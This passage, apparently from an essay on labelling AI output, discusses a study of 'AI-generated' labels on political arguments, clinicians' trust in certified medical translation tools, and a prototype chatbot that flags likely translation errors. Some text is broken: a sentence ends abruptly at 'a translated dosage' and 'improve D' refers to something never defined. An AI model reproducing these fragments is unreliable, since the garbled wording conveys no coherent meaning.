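People may also believe a label without being influenced by it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. Most believed the label that named an AI or a human expert as the writer, but it didn't change how much the arguments persuaded them. Labels might have more effect on translations, because readers can weigh an argument for themselves regardless of who wrote it, but they can't do the same with a translated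 dosage.

A favourable label could make readers trust a tool too much. Clinicians told Deng and colleagues that they would like a medical society to test and approve translation software. One surgeon said of a certified tool, "I don't think I would question that." Certification might well lead hospitals to choose better software, but a surgeon who stopped questioning it would accept its remaining errors.

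A label that is the same on every sentence cannot help a reader choose between them. Robertson and colleagues built a prototype chatbot, TranslatorBot, that gives more specific warnings. For example, it alerts users when a quality model predicts a poor translation, or when the original and the translation seem to express different emotions. Such warnings could improve D, provided the software recognises the dangerous errors. In the physicians' trial, the quality rating gave its lowest grade to only two of the nine dangerous errors.
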